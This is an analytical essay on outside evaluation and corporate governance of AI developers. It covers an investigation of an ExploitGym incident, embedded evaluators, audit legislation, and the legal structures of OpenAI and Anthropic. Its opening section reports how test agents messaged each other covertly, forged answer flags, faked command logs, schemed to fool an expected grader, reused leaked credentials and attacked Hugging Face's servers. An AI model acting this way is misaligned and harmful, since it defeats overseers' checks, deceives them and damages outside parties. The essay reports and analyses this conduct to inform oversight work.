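*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public example of outside experts investigating an AI company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control them.

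In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write exploits. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to the test's creators, about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which means many agents had an impossible task.

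The agents could install software from a package store called Artifactory, which didn't hide users' activity from one another. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there by creating directories, and more than 50 others found them within a few hours. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them produce the flag for any task.

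The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning logs show that they expected a grader to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Instead of simply submitting the flags, hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool the grader they expected. They built easier versions of the target programs and tried to fake the record of their commands. Some ended their runs so that the others could learn what happened when an agent submitted an answer.

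On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and shared them. The agents were trying to see other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the grader worked. Early the next day the same agent designed a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated data when queried. By the afternoon another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents had joined the attack.

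Wijk and his co-authors counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the grader, rather than to steal the answers. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cyber filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked commands or results. All the fakes the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but better ones would have been harder to find.

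OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. In their drafts, they pointed out the gaps in this data, and OpenAI had them back twice in August. On the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word all over the messages, was part of an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage of some project.

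Over six days they also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request each dataset because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Three people could not have read that much in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. Among other checks, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts that produced them, which suggested that their transcripts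 covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and OpenAI chose the dates. The investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. They also did not cover the message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's systems, which continued after 13 July. As a result, their report is strong evidence of what the agents did in that period, but it contains no independent judgement of whether OpenAI had been careless.

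OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

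Wijk and his co-authors were unusually frank about another pressure. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and I see no sign in the report that they softened a major finding, but any investigator who needs a company's invitation will face the same pressure.

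METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and study their training data. The Hugging Face investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their terms didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

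### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". The first of these "embedded evaluators" started at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI announced a more limited programme in November.

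Six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and about the same access as the staff who assess risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It fears the design could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

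Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for evidence that models undermine their developers' controls. Staff from Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. The fourth organisation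 is Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what internal risk teams can use | Material tied to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
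| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo faces a further restriction. It can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system has been broken for weeks, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone, but it can ask OpenAI to confirm it and can report a refusal. The rule has some justification, since one employee's remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over the evidence that outsiders are most likely to pick up by being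 in the building.

In the NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

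The arrangements depend on employees who are willing to talk. Shortly before its announcement, OpenAI fired three safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that he and another of the three, Mikita Balesni, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell whose account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, staff who saw the firings may tell the assessors less.

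Evaluators with deep access have already disagreed with a developer in public. In November METR published a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data and interviews. This was an older project, separate from the embedded team's work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

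According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so add to the risk METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

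### Promises and legal duties

Companies can withdraw voluntary access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, then seems to have had no special access to new models for about a year. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so they can still withdraw access. It may have had some effect, though. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments support its commitments under the accord.

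The EU's code of practice has more force. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's duties apply to them either way, and following the code is the simplest way to show that they comply. Signatories must use independent evaluators for models that pose a systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must give these evaluators appropriate access, time and resources, but the code doesn't define how much is appropriate. A developer could argue that API access and a few weeks are appropriate, and the evaluator would have no agreed standard to cite against that.

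American states have started to write audits into law. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits of large frontier developers. Under California's AB 1405, auditors enrol in a registry run by a state agency, and anyone can report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. The registry helps people find out who is doing the auditing, but doesn't by itself make any developer open its records.

Congress is considering a national rule on outside review. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER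 Act. It would require review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

By the end of November the bill hadn't become law and Trahan was rewriting it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Trahan may not need his support in the House next year. The president, who praises the companies' self-policing, could still veto the bill.

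Some reasonable arguments favour voluntary access for now. Evaluators are still learning what to ask for, and a law passed this year might require tests that are useless in two years. The voluntary programmes have produced more detailed public evidence than any legal audit so far. A company facing fines may also give its auditors only what the law demands, whereas OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice without being required to.

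But an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement can't compel a developer to cooperate. Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the government and can't be removed by the bank. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing about 80 incidents, including the one involving Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents about its safeguards, which were outside the terms that METR and Redwood accepted.

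### How independent the evaluators are

Outside experts' work needs funding, and developers have the most money. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates but accepts free access and computing credits. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which shows that an evaluator can find other funding. It is less clear that donors will support dozens of organisations on that scale.

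Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also run a joint business group. A damaging report could therefore cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Company auditors have had the same conflict for decades, and the collapse of Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen also sold it consulting work, led Congress to restrict such arrangements in 2002. A public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that developers controlled neither the choice nor the payment. Developers would probably complain that the body's evaluators didn't understand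 the technology.

Outside experts who understand powerful AI have often worked for its developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before he started the organisation that METR grew out of, and later became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. Their experience makes them better at the work, but it also means that evaluators are judging former colleagues. A young researcher at a non-profit may also be hoping for a much better-paid job at the company under review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A long cooling-off period protects independence but may put off the best candidates, since there are few other places to work.

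The evaluators' influence also covers only a small part of the subject. OpenAI's four partners will study whether its models deceive people, whether its monitoring works and what happens inside the models during training. METR's work at Anthropic is about risk. None of the published terms includes assessing whether a developer should release the weights of an older model, whether Anthropic was right to refuse a particular hospital access to Mythos, or whether the price excludes people who need the technology.

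This is because developers invited safety experts in response to public fear about incidents, and most of these organisations have no special knowledge of competition or fair access. But a good safety evaluation can affect who gets a model, since "too dangerous to release" is the main reason developers give for restricting one. If evaluators could publish their own estimate of how much a release would add to existing risks, other people could more easily challenge or defend a restriction. At present the developer usually makes that estimate and decides how to act on it. Outsiders who wanted more say over whom OpenAI serves had to contest its legal structure instead.

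## Binding a company to the public interest

A company's promise to serve the public is most effective when outsiders can sue over it or replace the people who break it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written such promises into their legal documents. Most of these promises are to benefit humanity in general rather than to provide access to the technology, and a company can claim to benefit humanity while keeping every model closed.

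### Who can enforce what

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Against whom | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity's stated purpose | The state attorney general | The charity and its directors | Whatever the purpose includes, which can be access |
| Public benefit corporation status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The company's directors | A general benefit, balanced against profit |
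| A settlement with an attorney general | That attorney general | The company and its parent charity | The agreed terms |
| A trust that elects directors | The trustees | Directors, by replacing them | A general benefit |
| A contract to share profits | Whoever the contract names | The company | Money |
| Public share ownership | The public body holding the shares | The company's directors | Money, and some influence if the shares carry votes |
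| Publishing weights under a permissive licence | Users, who already have the file | Nobody needs to be sued | Access to that model, but not the next one |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, a court will normally accept the balance they strike if they were well informed, had no personal stake and didn't do something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A hospital that Anthropic refused access to Mythos couldn't sue on this ground unless it owned that many shares.

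Public benefit corporation status is therefore more useful to directors who want to give something up for the public than to outsiders who want to force them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered such a high price that their duty to shareholders left them little choice but to accept. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have also considered what the sale would mean for the forum.

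Few listed companies have this status, and the others are far smaller than Anthropic. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after going public. We can't learn much from them about what happens when the public purpose would cost a company hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, Musk's AI company, had dropped it by May 2024, a few months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

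Appointing independent guardians for a company's mission can backfire. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the risk that guardians will harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling in the West Bank. Unilever could do this despite the directors' legal powers because it owned the assets.

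### OpenAI's promises from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a charity. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, stated that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is the closest that either company's legal documents have come to protecting access. The wording was weak because it only required OpenAI to try, and OpenAI itself would judge when openness was applicable.

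As early as January 2016, OpenAI's founders also rejected the plain reading of its name. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI later published, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, not that OpenAI had to share the science. Musk, then a co-founder and donor, replied that he agreed. In 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, which now committed it to seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit. A paid API is a form of distribution, so the new wording no longer conflicted with keeping weights secret.

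OpenAI's 2018 charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. It also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

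OpenAI was a charity, and donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the charity. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the charity $2 billion. The charity's directors controlled the company and had no duty to increase its profits.

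They used that control in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Two of the three directors who had voted against him and then faced this pressure resigned. Nobody had to challenge the dismissal in court, because more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the directors legally in control of a company with few staff.

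Supporters of independent control can reply that the directors explained themselves badly and acted without allies. But any oversight body that tries to restrain an AI company will face the same problem, because the staff can leave and a partner such as Microsoft controls much of the compute, even if the body can dismiss one person.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its company into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. The charity would hold shares and spend the proceeds on good causes. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had the power to object. Attorneys general oversee charities because the people a charity is meant to help, in this case all of humanity, usually can't sue it themselves.

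A coalition called Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general in April 2025. It included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. The coalition asked them to stop the plan and keep the charity in control, and listed the safeguards it thought the public would lose. In May, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the charity would remain in charge. The two states accepted a revised plan on 28 October 2025.

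| Safeguard the coalition wanted to keep | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Kept for safety and security decisions; otherwise the directors balance the two |
| Directors with a charitable duty that the states can enforce | Kept at the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation |
| Capped profits for investors | Removed |
| Independent directors | The foundation had a year to ensure that two of its directors were not also on the company's board |
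| AGI belongs to the charity | Not kept; the company holds the technology |
| OpenAI stops competing and helps a safer rival | Still in the charter, but outsiders have no clear way to enforce it |

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) follows a year and a half of investigation. It says that, as a result, OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. The more detailed terms give the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can order precautions, including halting a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the states before major changes to its governance.

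The coalition won its main demand, though it was only one source of pressure, and the attorneys general had the legal power it lacked. The result is weaker than the old structure on paper. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but when the deal closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have had to dismiss themselves. According to Fortune, Fried, one of the people behind the Ben & Jerry's comparison, argues that becoming a public benefit corporation didn't solve OpenAI's underlying problem.

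The foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation said it would spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. That spending could do a great deal of good, but it doesn't share OpenAI's models. None of the terms requires OpenAI to publish weights, limit prices or tell applicants why it refused them access.

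These terms are stronger than any voluntary commitment because the states can enforce them whether or not OpenAI's competitors make similar promises. But attorneys general are elected politicians with limited staff, and members of the public can't force them to act. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a safety issue, the loss of control of its agents. Nobody has tried to use the settlement to widen access, and its terms provide very little basis for doing so.

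### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared plan for a non-profit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. He wanted the court to remove Altman, among other changes. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor of xAI.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP. They therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had made its founders an enforceable promise, or whether it had broken one. The verdict doesn't show that the 2025 restructuring was good for the public, and it doesn't prevent the attorneys general, who weren't parties, from enforcing their own agreement.

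Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep quiet for a few years. If he won the appeal, he would probably get another trial rather than a judgment in his favour. Deadlines for suing do create a real difficulty, because a company can move away from its original purpose gradually, by amending a certificate one year and adding investors the next, and a donor may not know which step to challenge until the deadline has passed.

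The case made public evidence that no regulator had produced. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness, and the parties had to hand over emails, messages and diary entries. Getting this evidence took a lawsuit funded by one of the richest people in the world, who runs a competing developer.

### Anthropic's board, seat by seat

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI before its crisis and gave their company a different structure. Time reports that when investors and customers asked in November 2023 whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees with the power to elect directors, and has no parent charity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design, explained in *Anthropic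 Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board over time.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic published its share prospectus in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS. Anthropic says it designed the trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

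The prospectus sets out five kinds of share, described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On certain protected matters only |
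| F | One share, held by the founders together | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | One share, held by the trust | No | Elects the directors reserved for the trust |

The single Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If A is the number of Class A votes, the founders' share counts for

F = (50.1 / 49.9) × A

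When Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 11.04 billion. The founders can therefore sell shares, give them away or bring in new investors without losing control of the vote. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei can't direct it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders, and only then might public investors matter.

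The seven seats on the board divide as follows, according to Boston 25 News.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | Shareholders, so in practice the founders | Nobody, while at least four founders agree |
| One | The trust nominates and elects | The board's nominating committee, which must consent to any appointment or removal |

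Some reports, including The Tech Portal's, count the last seat as the trust's, which gives it four of the seven directors. The trust does vote on that seat, but the nominating committee can block its choice, and the founders will probably control that committee. Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

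If the trustees decided that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model and that Dario Amodei should be dismissed, they could not do it themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they have no role in daily management and can only choose directors. Four directors would have to vote to dismiss him. The trustees could replace any of their own three directors who hesitated, but they could not replace the seventh without the committee's consent. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the vote would fail by four to three.

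The arrangement also limits the founders, who can fill only three seats by themselves and can't install a friendly seventh director unless the trust nominates one. Whoever holds the seventh seat when an argument starts is very powerful, because neither group can remove that director alone. Gadinis similarly concluded that the trustees can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point and "may not be able to remove a majority".

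### Changing the trust or overruling it

The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trust can lose its powers. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic presented this as protection against an arrangement that nobody had tried before. It also let investors with enough shares abolish the body meant to restrain them.

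Under the new structure, this power has moved towards the people who work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would use their Class E votes, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. These voters have less to gain from a higher share price than an investment fund does, so the change makes it harder for Wall Street to get rid of the trust. But they work for the founders, and at OpenAI in 2023 employees did more than any other group to defeat the directors.

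The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that Anthropic takes the share back, without payment, only after a further 450 days. After that, holders of Class A shares elect the directors that the trust doesn't. They will elect about a third of the board each year, so an outside buyer would need more than one annual meeting to replace most directors, and the trust would keep its seats.

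The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that Anthropic's leaders had never had them. The trust used to be the main protection against investors, but it now shares that role with seven executives it was partly meant to supervise.

### The listing and the computing bill

Anthropic's legal purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On 19 November 2026 it listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share, raising $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion at that price, or $1.5 trillion counting every promised share, and calls the listing the largest initial public offering on record.

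Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a figure of $417 billion, but that covers only future leases of compute and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the total commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, and the $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than one year's revenue. However, revenue had grown by 47% in one quarter, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

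Those payments make it more expensive to hold a model back. A developer that rents chips by the hour can stop renting them when it delays a release, but Anthropic has contracts to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $252 billion whether or not it uses the computing. In June, the US government forced it to withdraw its best model for under three weeks. If safety required a six-month withdrawal, Anthropic would still have to make the payments. Investors can't outvote the founders, but suppliers and lenders can sue if the company doesn't pay them.

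Anthropic defends itself by saying it told investors all this before they bought. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the prospectus warned that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with financial interests and lower the value of the shares. The company describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely, stayed together afterwards and promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. On this view, the founders' vote protects the mission from outside shareholders, who are the main threat to it.

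The critics are more worried about the founders. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus presents self-improving AI as something Anthropic must achieve or lose to its rivals. He considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, since few of its members know much about AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he also credits the company with taking bold positions that required real sacrifice.

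Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, which hasn't clearly happened yet. The structure lets Anthropic give up a great deal of money for safety, which most listed companies would find hard to justify. Whether it does so depends on the judgement of about a dozen people. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that buying shares or paying for Claude gives nobody else a say.

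A stronger trust would not necessarily widen access either. Its trustees could decide in good faith that humanity benefits most if Anthropic never publishes model weights and limits its best models to a few hundred organisations. The trust's purpose doesn't mention open models, prices or applicants' rights, so the trust would not help someone who thinks the main danger is concentrated power.

### Claims on the profits

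If a company can't or won't share its technology, the public might still get a share of what it earns. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. Each of the seven founders also owned about 240 million shares, so the 80% they have pledged to charity would come to roughly $112 billion. But Anthropic and its founders decide what counts as a good cause, and a pledge is much easier to break than a gift already made.

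The Windfall Clause is an attempt to turn that kind of pledge into a contract. In 2020, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that developers sign a promise to give away part of any profits so large that they make up a noticeable fraction of the world economy. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing now and gains some goodwill with staff and the public, but it would have much less reason to sign once it had earned them.

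Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each additional slice. Here it is with the world's annual output rounded to $100 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $10 trillion | 50% |

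A company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay nothing on the first $100 billion and 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion. It would then pay 20% of the last $1 trillion, or $200 billion:

0 + (0.01 × $900 billion) + (0.20 × $1,000 billion) = $209 billion

That is about 10% of its profit, or about $25 for every person alive. At $150 billion of profit, it would pay only $500 million. Anthropic's best quarterly operating profit in 2026 was $974 million, so Anthropic would owe nothing.

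A company could avoid the payment by moving profits into a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or by spending the money on more chips before it counted as profit. Competitors that refused to sign would have more money to invest. A court would also probably struggle to force a company that earned a fiftieth of the world's output to pay. And a company could renegotiate its commitment. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was supposed to send the excess to the charity, but OpenAI negotiated the cap away in 2025, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion. Supporters could reply that the states had to approve that change and obtained concessions in return, and that they would have had less to bargain with if there had been no cap.

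Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill for 50% public ownership of AI companies goes much further. It is appealing because the public's writing went into the training data and taxpayers funded much of the early research. If AI takes a large part of what workers now earn, public ownership of half the industry would also return some of that income to them without anyone having to predict which jobs will disappear.

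Buying half of Anthropic at the listing price would cost the government about $550 billion. If the government instead took new shares without paying for them, existing shareholders' stakes would fall by half, and they would probably sue, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A tax that companies could pay in shares might survive that challenge more easily. Investors who expected to lose half their returns would also invest less in training, which supporters of slower development might welcome.

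A government that both regulates an AI company and owns half of it profits when the company avoids an expensive safety rule. Separating the two roles would help, for example by giving the shares to an independent fund like Norway's, but the finance ministry would still notice a fall in income. Giving shares directly to citizens would remove some of the conflict of interest, but people who need cash could easily sell their shares to wealthier people.

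Owning half of a company does not guarantee half the control. If the public held half of Anthropic's Class A shares under the present rules, it would have just under 25% of the general vote and could not elect any directors. If it held Class N shares, it would have a financial stake but no vote. A law meant to influence who gets access would have to specify voting rights or board seats, and a duty to use them for that purpose.

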